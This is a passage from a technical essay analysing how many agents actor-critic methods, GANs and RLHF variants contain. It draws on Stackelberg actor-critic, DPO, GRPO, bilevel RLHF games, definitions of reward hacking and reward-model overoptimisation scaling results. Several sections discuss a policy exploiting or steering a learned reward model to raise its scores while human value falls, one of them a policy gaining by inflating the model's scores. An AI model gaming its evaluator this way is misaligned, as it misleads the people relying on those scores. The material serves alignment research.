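Standard training gives a critic no push towards steering in the first place. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, set out the difference between the two kinds of update. Let $w$ be the critic's parameters, $\phi$ the actor's parameters, $L$ the critic's error and $J$ the actor's objective. The standard update lowers $L$ by following its gradient $\nabla_w L$, which treats the actor as fixed. A critic that anticipates the actor's response would follow

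$$\nabla_w L \;-\; (\nabla_{\phi w} J)^{\top}\, (\nabla_{\phi}^2 J)^{-1}\, \nabla_{\phi} L$$

The second term combines how the actor's best response shifts when the critic changes with how that shift alters the critic's error. Standard training omits this term.

Zheng and colleagues put the term back for one network at a time. They named the method after Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and expects a follower to respond in its own interest. On simulated robots, versions of DDPG with the critic as leader generally did better than ordinary DDPG, except on Walker2d. Versions with the actor as leader always did better than those with the critic as leader.

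The weaker results for critic leaders are not evidence of steering. In those versions, $L$ is an average over stored past actions, and the actor affects it only through the value that the critic's target assigns to the actor's next action. A one-step task has no next action, so the second term would be zero. Zheng and colleagues' simplest algorithm measures the error on the actor's current actions, but it compares the prediction with the expected return instead of a single random reward. A flexible enough critic could then reach zero error on either action, so favouring the more predictable one would not lower its error. They also ran that algorithm only with the actor as leader.

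The steering in the example needs a critic that anticipates the actor, an error measured on current actions, and random rewards. None of the tested algorithms has all three. Zheng and colleagues attribute the ranking to the convenient mathematical shape of squared error, which makes the critic's best response easier to approximate than the actor's. The critic is therefore the more natural follower.

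### When the actor anticipates the critic

Anticipation has the opposite effect when the actor is the one looking ahead. An actor that expects the critic to learn the true expected reward of whichever action it takes will compare actions by those rewards. At the stuck report of (0.24, 0.1), this actor would expect its rating to rise to 0.73 after switching to action 1, so it would switch. Its utility is still the critic's prediction, but it behaves as if its utility were the reward.

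Zheng and colleagues give an example where simple algebra can check this. The actor chooses a number $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the reward is $-a^2/5$, so the best choice is 0. The critic predicts $wa$, where $w$ is its only parameter. Its best fit to the current action is $w = -a/5$.

Under standard training, the actor raises $a$ when $w$ is positive and lowers it when $w$ is negative. If $a$ is above 0, the critic gradually learns a negative $w$ and the actor lowers $a$. But the critic lags, so $a$ overshoots 0 before $w$ changes sign, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The pair circles the best choice many times before settling.

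Now let the actor anticipate the critic's response. Substituting $w = -a/5$ into the actor's objective $wa$ gives

$$J = -\frac{a^2}{5}$$

which is exactly the reward. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation the circling disappears, and the pair moves almost straight to the best choice. The one-agent description would predict where standard training ends up in this example, but it would miss the circling on the way. With an anticipating actor, it also comes close to describing the path.

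In larger tests, the versions with the actor as leader did at least as well as the ordinary algorithms on every task. In CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, an actor leader with one critic update per actor update did better than the ordinary algorithm with 80. The gains were smaller for soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied and that already converges fairly directly.

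The actor still has to explore in these experiments, because it estimates how the critic would respond from sampled actions and can't do that for an action it never samples. The proof of convergence is also local, so it covers only training that starts close enough to a stable solution.

The method also lets an engineer choose how much of the critic's learning the actor takes into account. For numerical stability, Zheng and colleagues add a constant $\lambda$ to the calculation of the follower's response. At $\lambda = 0$ the leader anticipates the response in full, and as $\lambda$ grows the update approaches the standard one.

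### An accurate critic whose actor can't affect the reward

A policy with an accurate critic doesn't always behave like a reward maximiser. The generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images, is an example. One network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is real or generated. The generator trains to get high ratings from the discriminator. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, show that one can view a GAN as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. They also note that both kinds of system have a reputation for being hard to train.

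If a coin toss decides whether the discriminator receives a real photograph or a generated one, and the reward is 1 for a real photograph and 0 for a fake, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the generator produces. An agent that maximised this reward would have no reason to prefer one image to another. The generator still learns to make convincing images because it is trained to raise the discriminator's rating, not the reward.

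The two networks' objectives also conflict, whereas those of an ordinary actor and critic need not. Once the fakes are indistinguishable from photographs, the discriminator can do no better than predict 0.5 for every image. Its expected squared error is then 0.25, the highest that an accurate prediction of a 0-or-1 reward can have. In the one-step actor-critic, the actor's success also raised the critic's lowest possible error, but only because the better action happened to have less predictable rewards. If action 1 had earned a reward 90% of the time, that error would have fallen to 0.09, and the switch would have helped both networks.

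A GAN can be described as one agent only if its utility is something other than the reward, such as how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

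## How a learned reward model changes the count

In the systems discussed so far, something outside the two networks determines the reward, and one of the networks learns to predict it. In RLHF, the reward is the output of a trained network. Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, a component is an agent only if it adapts, so the answer depends on whether the engineers keep updating the reward model while the policy trains.

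### The graph

Six variables describe one round of RLHF. The policy receives a prompt $X$ and writes a response $A$. The reward model supplies $M$, a list with one score for each possible response, much as the critic supplied $Q$. The policy's utility $Y$ is the score of its response, $M(A)$, minus the KL penalty. $H$ is the human judgement of the response. The reward model's utility $W$ is the negative of its fitting loss, so it is high when the scores agree with the human judgements.

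The prompt affects the response, the scores and the judgement. The response affects the judgement and both utilities. The scores also affect both utilities, but the judgement affects only $W$. No arrow runs from $H$ to $Y$, so human judgement can influence the policy only by changing the scores.

Engineers can freeze the reward model while the policy trains, refit it between rounds on judgements of the policy's new responses, or update both networks in the same training step.

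### A frozen reward model

A small constructed example shows the difference. It ignores the KL penalty and assumes that people rate each response directly instead of comparing pairs.

| Response | Human value | Score at first | Score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With the first set of scores, the policy picks response 3, which people like least. If an experimenter changes what people value, say by raising the value they place on response 1 to 0.95, the policy still picks response 3. If the experimenter lowers the score of response 3 to 0.4, the policy switches to response 2. If the experimenter reverses the sign of $Y$, the policy switches to response 1, which had the lowest score. The arrow from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{A}$ is terminal, so the policy is an agent and its utility is the score.

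The frozen reward model isn't a second agent, because its scoring rule stays the same whatever changes elsewhere. An analyst can still calculate the fitting loss, but no rule changes in response to it. The reward model also doesn't meet Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a non-trivial agent, since a frozen scoring rule is the same in every context.

### Changes made before the fit

If the experimenter instead changes people's values before the engineers fit the reward model, the scores change to match the new values, and the policy changes with them.

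The closest formal precedent is the content recommender described earlier. If engineers fitted its user model to past clicks, its policy responds to how recommendations change people's opinions. The mechanised graph represents this response with an arrow into $\tilde{U}$, the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from $\tilde{U}$ to the policy. If the predictions came from a different procedure, the arrow into $\tilde{U}$ may be missing. Kenton and colleagues point out that the ordinary diagram is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from it which one applies.

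A reward model fitted to human judgements is in the same position as the fitted user model. If confident wording sways raters, the reward model will score it higher and the policy will learn to use it. If raters had been harder to sway, the policy would have learned something else.

The fitted user model doesn't appear as a second agent in the recommender, though. Predicted clicks have no effects in the graph that an experimenter could cut, and the user model would follow the data in any case, so the arrow into $\tilde{U}$ isn't terminal. The procedure drops that arrow when it turns the mechanised graph into a diagram of agents.

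The RLHF graph differs because it includes the fitting loss, $W$. The reward model's rule responds to the mechanism of $W$, and it would stop responding if the scores, $M$, had no effect on anything. The arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to that rule is terminal, which makes $M$ a decision and $W$ its utility. If we leave $W$ out, the reward model becomes like the user model, a part that adapts without being an agent.

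Jørgensen and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on whether somebody draws the loss as a node, because it treats a utility as a function of the variables rather than a variable itself. They argue that if one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, the two utilities are linked by logic, not cause, so they shouldn't be separate nodes. With or without a node, the fitting loss is a function of the scores, the response and the judgement, and a reward model that minimises it in every context is an agent under their definition.

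### Refitting on the policy's own responses

Suppose the engineers now collect people's ratings of what the policy writes. It has been writing response 3, which people rate at 0.2, so refitting the reward model lowers that response's score from 0.9 to 0.2. The policy then switches to response 2. If people later came to value response 2 at only 0.1, the next refit would lower its score and the policy would switch to response 1.

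Human values now affect the policy only through the reward model, just as the environment affected the actor only through the critic. An arrow also runs from the policy's rule to the reward model's rule, because what the policy writes determines which scores get corrected. Neither arrow between the two rules is terminal. With $W$ in the graph, the procedure finds two agents.

| When people's values change | Do the scores respond? | Does the policy respond? | Does the policy affect the scoring rule? | Agents |
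|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fit, with the reward model frozen | No | No | No | 1 |
| Before the fit, with the reward model frozen afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Between refits | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Whether the refitted pair can also count as one agent depends on how accurate the scores become. If every score matched the human value, we could substitute the human values into the policy's rule, as in the proof of Proposition 17, and get a single agent that maximises human judgement. This agent differs from the one in the frozen case, whose utility is the score.

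Refitting doesn't guarantee this accuracy. If response 2 had started with a score of 0.4, the policy would have moved from response 3 to response 1 and stayed there. Nobody would have judged response 2, so its score would have remained too low. This is the underrated-action problem from the actor-critic, and it has the same remedy, which is to collect judgements of some responses that the policy doesn't currently favour. Some evidence suggests that repeated refitting helps in practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds in a controlled benchmark.

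### Critics and reward models compared

A critic and a reward model both score what the policy does, but different things correct them.

| | Critic | Frozen reward model | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The return that the current policy will earn | Which responses people prefer | Which responses people prefer |
| What corrects it | Rewards, as they arrive | Nothing | New human judgements |
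| Does it adapt during policy training? | Yes | No | Between rounds |

Trying an overrated action corrects a critic, but writing response 3 doesn't correct the frozen reward model. The reward is 0.9 each time the policy writes it, because the reward is the reward model's score. In a PPO run, the critic will learn to correctly predict 0.9 for response 3, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the reward model is accurate.

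It also follows that the policy and the critic in a PPO run can be two agents, each with its own utility, even when the reward model is frozen. An analyst can often merge them into one agent that maximises the score, using the same kind of substitution as before. The merged agent can't be one that maximises human judgement, because nothing in the run responds to human judgement.

### Methods that remove a component

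Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use it in the following form. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

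The update makes a response more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a group contains each of the three responses once, the original scores give about −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, which pushes the policy towards response 3. The refitted scores give about 0.39, 0.98 and −1.37, which pushes it towards response 2.

GRPO compares each response's reward with the group mean instead of a critic's prediction. Training can't change how that mean is calculated, so the mean doesn't count as an agent. GRPO therefore contains one agent if the reward model is frozen and two if it is refitted.

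*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses a programmatic verifier instead of a reward model. Each task comes with a reference solution, and the verifier rewards an answer that matches it. The verifier doesn't learn, so a policy trained with GRPO against it is the only agent.

That agent's utility is passing the check, which isn't quite the same as being correct. Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares mathematical answers. Of the 360 responses it accepted, 345 were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, often because it couldn't parse the format. Training against such a program pushes a policy to write answers the program can parse, as well as answers that are correct. Removing the learned scorer simplifies the count, but an analyst still has to work out what the score measures.

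Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the reward model as a separate network. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, with $\beta$ again the coefficient of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

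$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels, and we can fit the policy to the human choices directly by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left( \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right)$$

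One network now does both jobs. Its probabilities determine what it writes, and their ratios to the reference policy's probabilities serve as scores. The procedure can find at most one agent here, and that agent's utility during training is how well its probabilities predict the recorded choices. In standard DPO, the network doesn't write any responses for people to judge. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) contrasts this with RLHF on fresh samples, noting that the DPO loss depends on an off-policy dataset, one that the current policy didn't generate. If people's values change after the engineers collect the data, the policy won't adjust, just as it wouldn't with a frozen reward model.

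DPO also keeps any errors in the data. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability. If the comparisons reflect the human values, the trained policy writes response 2 about 88% of the time. If they reflect the flawed scores, it writes response 3 about 94% of the time. A separate reward model fitted perfectly to the same comparisons would lead to the same policy in both cases.

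A separate reward model can still be useful in practice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that updating the policy directly, without a reward model, did somewhat better than RLHF on a fixed dataset, but could not compete with an algorithm that alternated between updating a reward model and updating the policy. The comparison covers only the variants the researchers tried, and a simulator made the choices.

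### RLHF as a game

Several researchers describe the refitted case as a game with two players. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower of a Stackelberg game. The policy has parameters $\theta$ and the reward model has parameters $\phi$. The leader's problem is to maximise

$$F(\theta) = \mathcal{J}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

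Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the expected score minus the KL penalty, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's loss on responses the policy generates. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another.

The leader should count the effect of its responses on the next version of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that this is the same as training on an adjusted reward:

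$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle \bar{g},\, I(x,y) \rangle$$

$I(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters if response $y$ had slightly more weight in the model's training data. The vector $\bar{g}$ is the direction of shift that most raises the policy's scores. Standard training uses only the score and omits the second term, much as standard actor-critic training omits the actor's effect on the critic.

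The omission does the most harm when the reward model can't correct one score without changing another. Suppose a single number $h$ sets two scores in the example, so that response 2 gets $h$ and response 3 gets $h + 0.3$. At $h = 0.6$ the scores are the same as before, and the policy writes response 3. To lower response 3's score to 0.2, the refit has to lower $h$ to −0.1, which also lowers response 2's score to −0.1. The policy moves to response 1 and stays there, although people prefer response 2.

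A policy that anticipated the refit would compare the scores each response would have after people judged it. Those scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, so it would settle on response 2. Response 3 would then have a score of 1.0, but the policy wouldn't switch to it, because it would expect that score to fall to 0.2 if it did.

This holds more generally for ratings. Suppose engineers fit a reward model with a freely adjustable constant to ratings of the policy's own responses, minimising squared error. The model's average score on those responses then equals their average human value, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error. $F$ is therefore the average human value minus the penalty, and an anticipating policy maximises that even if some individual scores are wrong. The argument doesn't apply to comparisons, where the constant cancels out.

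Anticipation also gives the policy a reason to influence the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues note that a response earns a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that response. They argue that an anticipating policy would correct itself, because it would discount overrated responses. The argument about the constant supports this claim when the feedback consists of ratings. When it consists of comparisons, or of judgements that the policy can sway, an analyst would have to check whether the policy gains more from improving its responses or from inflating the reward model's scores.

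Their experiments test simpler versions of the adjustment. One subtracts a multiple of the gap between a response's score and its true value. In the three-response example, a multiple of 1 would turn every score into the human value, but only because the gap is calculated from that value. A second version estimates the gap from how the reward model changed between its last two updates, so it doesn't need the true value when choosing responses.

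They tried both on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A second, frozen Llama model stood in for human judges, and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions from a test of truthfulness. The version with access to the true preferences won 440 comparisons against standard training and lost 256. The version without access won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. This second result, a small advantage, is the relevant one for real training, where nobody has that access.

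*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* reverses the order of play. It puts the reward predictor's loss at the upper level and the policy's training at the lower one, so the reward predictor is trained to account for the policy's response. This resembles the steering critic from the one-step task, because the reward predictor could lower its loss by steering the policy towards pairs of responses for which human choices are easier to predict.

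*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also has two players, but both are policies, so the game doesn't address whether a policy and its scorer are one agent or two. The leader commits to a response, and the follower then responds to it. The game uses human preferences between pairs of responses instead of numerical scores.

None of these games shows that RLHF contains two agents, because each model assumes two objectives from the start. The bilevel form can also be read as one agent, since substituting $\phi^*(\theta)$ leaves only $F(\theta)$ to maximise. But a policy under standard training doesn't follow the gradient of $F$. In the example with the shared number $h$, the policy ends at response 1, as the two-agent description predicts, while a single agent maximising $F$ would choose response 2.

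### Training both at once

Since 2025, several groups have updated the policy and the reward model together. Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, does this for mathematics problems. In each training step, GRPO first updates the policy using the reward model's scores. Math-Verify then picks one of the policy's correct responses, and an assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model is then trained to widen the gap between its scores for the two versions.

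Both rules adapt and each has its own objective, so the procedure would yield a count of two agents. Reference answers correct the reward model, which in turn affects the policy. This correction is indirect because the policy's own wrong responses never enter the reward model's training. An overrated response loses its high score only if it resembles the rewritten responses.

One small Qwen model averaged 54.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% after training against a frozen reward model and rose to 58.0% with Cooper. Training on Math-Verify's verdicts alone reached 57.5%. The experiment is good evidence that adapting the reward model can prevent a collapse, but weaker evidence that a learned reward model adds much when a reliable check is available.

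A reward model can also adapt without responding to people. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy writes a group of responses at each step. One output of the reward model learns to predict the group's average score, and another learns to separate the responses, using that prediction as an anchor, a process the title calls self-supervised improvement. If the reward model gets its training signal only from its own scores, a change in human values during the run won't affect either network. So the fact that both networks are learning doesn't show that human judgement is guiding either one.

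*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the activations the policy computes while processing text. The reward model can then score the same response differently because the policy has changed, even if the scoring rule hasn't. Only a change in the rule counts as adaptation under the procedure, so an experimenter would have to hold the hidden states fixed to tell whether the rule had changed.

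In other joint methods, the policy also has a direct source of reward. The generator in *RL Tango* (2025) is rewarded for correct final answers and also receives scores for individual steps from a second language model, which is itself trained by reinforcement learning. If an experimenter holds the second model fixed and changes which answers count as correct, the generator still adapts, whereas a policy in ordinary RLHF would not. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead sets a generator against a reward model that grades reasoning steps. The two networks train against each other, as in a GAN, so treating them as a single agent with the graded reward as its goal would describe them poorly.

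A network called a "reward model" can play different roles. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the researchers use reinforcement learning to train a reward model that writes critiques. A second model scores the critiques, and the researchers update it at each iteration before it scores the remaining data. For counting agents, the reward model is the policy, and the model that scores its critiques is the learned scorer.

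Some methods use one network for both jobs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trains a model to solve tasks and to judge whether its own solutions are correct, with a separate reward for each. If each kind of output adapts only to its own reward, the colouring rule gives two agents, even though an experimenter can't freeze one and train the other because they share weights.

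*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single network to write guidance for itself and then act on it. The guidance also supplies an internal reward, and one GRPO objective trains both the guidance and the actions on the combined return. Both decisions therefore serve the same utility, so the colouring rule assigns them to one agent. That rule also merges separate decision-makers who share a utility, as the assistance game showed, but here the same weights produce both the guidance and the action, and the network conditions the action on the guidance.

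## What the count implies for overoptimisation

A policy that trains against a frozen reward model can learn to write responses that score well but that people dislike. In the earlier three-response example, the policy settled on response 3, which had a score of 0.9 and a human value of 0.2. On a two-agent reading, the policy and the reward model are opponents, and the policy finds inputs that the reward model misjudges, whereas on a one-agent reading they form a single optimiser with a slightly wrong target. Both fit the example, but they lead to different expectations about what happens when engineers remove, enlarge or retrain the reward model.

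### The policy as its evaluator's opponent

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against building agents that aim for a high rating from a grader, meaning anything that evaluates plans. His main example, written with Garrett Baker, is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans more highly if they involve being near that teacher. The boy who cares about ratings will work a little less and spend more time around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgement, until his plans have nothing to do with school.

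This is partly the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated, which grows with the number of options and also affected the earlier critic's estimates. Turner adds that motive matters, because a boy who values hard work may also stumble on a plan he overrates but has no reason to look for one, and would avoid it if he foresaw the mistake. A boy who values ratings gains from the mistake. Turner concludes that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, with the actor trying to trick a grader that is trying not to be tricked.

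He therefore advises against trying to fix the design with more or smarter graders. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

Other researchers disputed how much of the problem comes from the grader. Rohin Shah replied that an agent with built-in values faces a similar risk. Suppose designers want an AI to value diamonds, but during training they mistakenly reward it for showing them a picture of one. The AI may then value pictures of diamonds and pursue those just as hard. From the designers' perspective, this system also has two parts with conflicting aims. Shah added that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its remaining errors, and that it could inspect the actor's reasoning as well as the finished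 plan. Turner answered that slightly wrong values usually do little damage, whereas a single badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest-rated one.

Wei Dai gave the example of charitable funders, who read many proposals, some written to impress. Funders respond by evaluating proposals more strictly, and nobody thinks the process is doomed. Turner agreed that funders should do this in a world full of applicants, but said that anyone designing a system from scratch would do better to leave such applicants out.

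Steven Byrnes suggested that Turner was really arguing against simple graders that are never updated and that face an enormous range of options. Under Kenton and colleagues' procedure, a grader that never changes doesn't count as an agent, so only one of the two opponents in Turner's argument has to adapt. Turner's grader can be a mathematical function inside the actor's own planning, so it need not exist as a separate object.

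Turner also limited the argument to what a trained agent wants. He did not object to grading an agent's behaviour during training, which is what a reward model does. The optimiser's curse still applies there, because training selects for high scores whatever the resulting policy wants. It applies even more plainly to best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program generates *n* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

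### One optimiser with the wrong target

The one-agent reading has a precise definition behind it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. If one function is the true reward and the other a proxy for it, an optimiser that moves from one of these policies to the other can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The definition mentions no grader and no second party.

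"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows a fixed plan, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

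That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to also clean the bedroom. Its average reward is 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from both, so the worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

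Nearly every reward model is hackable by this standard, so the definition is a poor guide to when overoptimisation will start. A reward model counts as hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the modelled reward while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that switch. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave the case of limited optimisation to later work.

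*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes a step in that direction. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions that some base policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting condition for hacking as

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ is the proxy, and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the best policy under the proxy. Hacking occurs if that policy scores lower on $r$ than the reference policy it started from.

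A proxy can correlate well with human value and still fail this test. The three responses used earlier have human values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2 and scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the reference policy writes the first response 50% of the time, the second 49% and the third 1%. The correlation between score and human value is then about 0.55, because the overrated third response is so rare. Best-of-*n* sampling gives the following averages.

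| Responses sampled | Score of the response kept | Its human value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Human value rises at first because response 2 correctly scores higher than response 1. Once the sample is large enough to contain response 3, value falls sharply while the score keeps rising. This happens even though the program contains no information about the reward model's weakness and neither network learns anything.

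### What each reading predicts

The clearest test is to remove the evaluator and train the policy directly on the same flawed data. Overoptimisation should stop if it consists of one network exploiting another's errors, but continue if it comes from a flawed target.

Enlarging the evaluator can't distinguish the two readings, because a bigger reward model should be both harder to fool and a more accurate target. Enlarging the policy is more informative. On the two-agent reading, a more capable policy should find more of the evaluator's mistakes, whereas on the one-agent reading only the accuracy of the target and the amount of optimisation should matter.

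Refitting the reward model on the policy's new responses should help whether the two are one agent or two. If they are two, the policy is an opponent that would then look for new mistakes in the reward model, which suggests that the benefit won't last. If they are one, each refit adds information about the responses that the policy now favours, so the benefit should accumulate.

| Change | Two-agent reading | One-agent reading |
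|---|---|---|
| Remove the evaluator | Overoptimisation stops | It continues if the data are flawed |
| Enlarge the evaluator | Less, while it outmatches the policy | Less, if its scores become more accurate |
| Enlarge the policy | More | About the same for a given amount of optimisation |
| Refit the evaluator | Relief, then new errors | Steady improvement |
| Train the evaluator against the policy | Less if the evaluator keeps up, with a risk of cycling | Less only if training brings in new information about what people want |
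| Combine several evaluators | The policy finds responses that fool them all | Less, if their errors are independent |

These are the unqualified versions of the readings. Turner would expect a flawed target to cause some harm in any design, and someone who prefers the one-agent reading can accept that a stronger policy optimises further in the same number of training steps.

### Gold and proxy reward models

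Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true value of each response, and asking people to judge every response is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from Ouyang and colleagues' work. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they set aside a tenth of these for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and recorded both the gold and proxy scores.

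They used two methods of optimisation, best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. To put both on one scale, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

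The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the points at which further optimisation starts to do harm:

$$d^*_{\mathrm{bon}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\mathrm{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Best-of-*n* loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of its own peak. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

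Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-*n* when they had only seen data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, each optimised against a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster, as the two-agent reading would suggest. But two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both models are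 far weaker than the ones Turner had in mind.

The amount of data used to train the proxy had a large effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times over made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The proxy needed more information about the gold model's preferences. If it were losing a contest of skill, extra training might be expected to help. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same test error hold up equally well, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

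A further result limits what the simplest one-agent account can explain. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(X \mid \hat X = \hat x) = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If signal and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise makes the real gain smaller than the proxy gain but never turns it into a loss. The measured gold scores did fall, so the proxies' errors must have had some other pattern. Large errors concentrated in rare responses, as in the three-response example, are enough to cause a fall.

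The one-agent reading also makes "optimisation pressure" sound more definite than it is. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, though this may depend on the training settings.

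### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation and related methods fit the policy to recorded choices without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods overoptimise too. There is no proxy score to plot, so the paper uses how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The curve $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes how these win rates change with the distance $d$ from the reference policy. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

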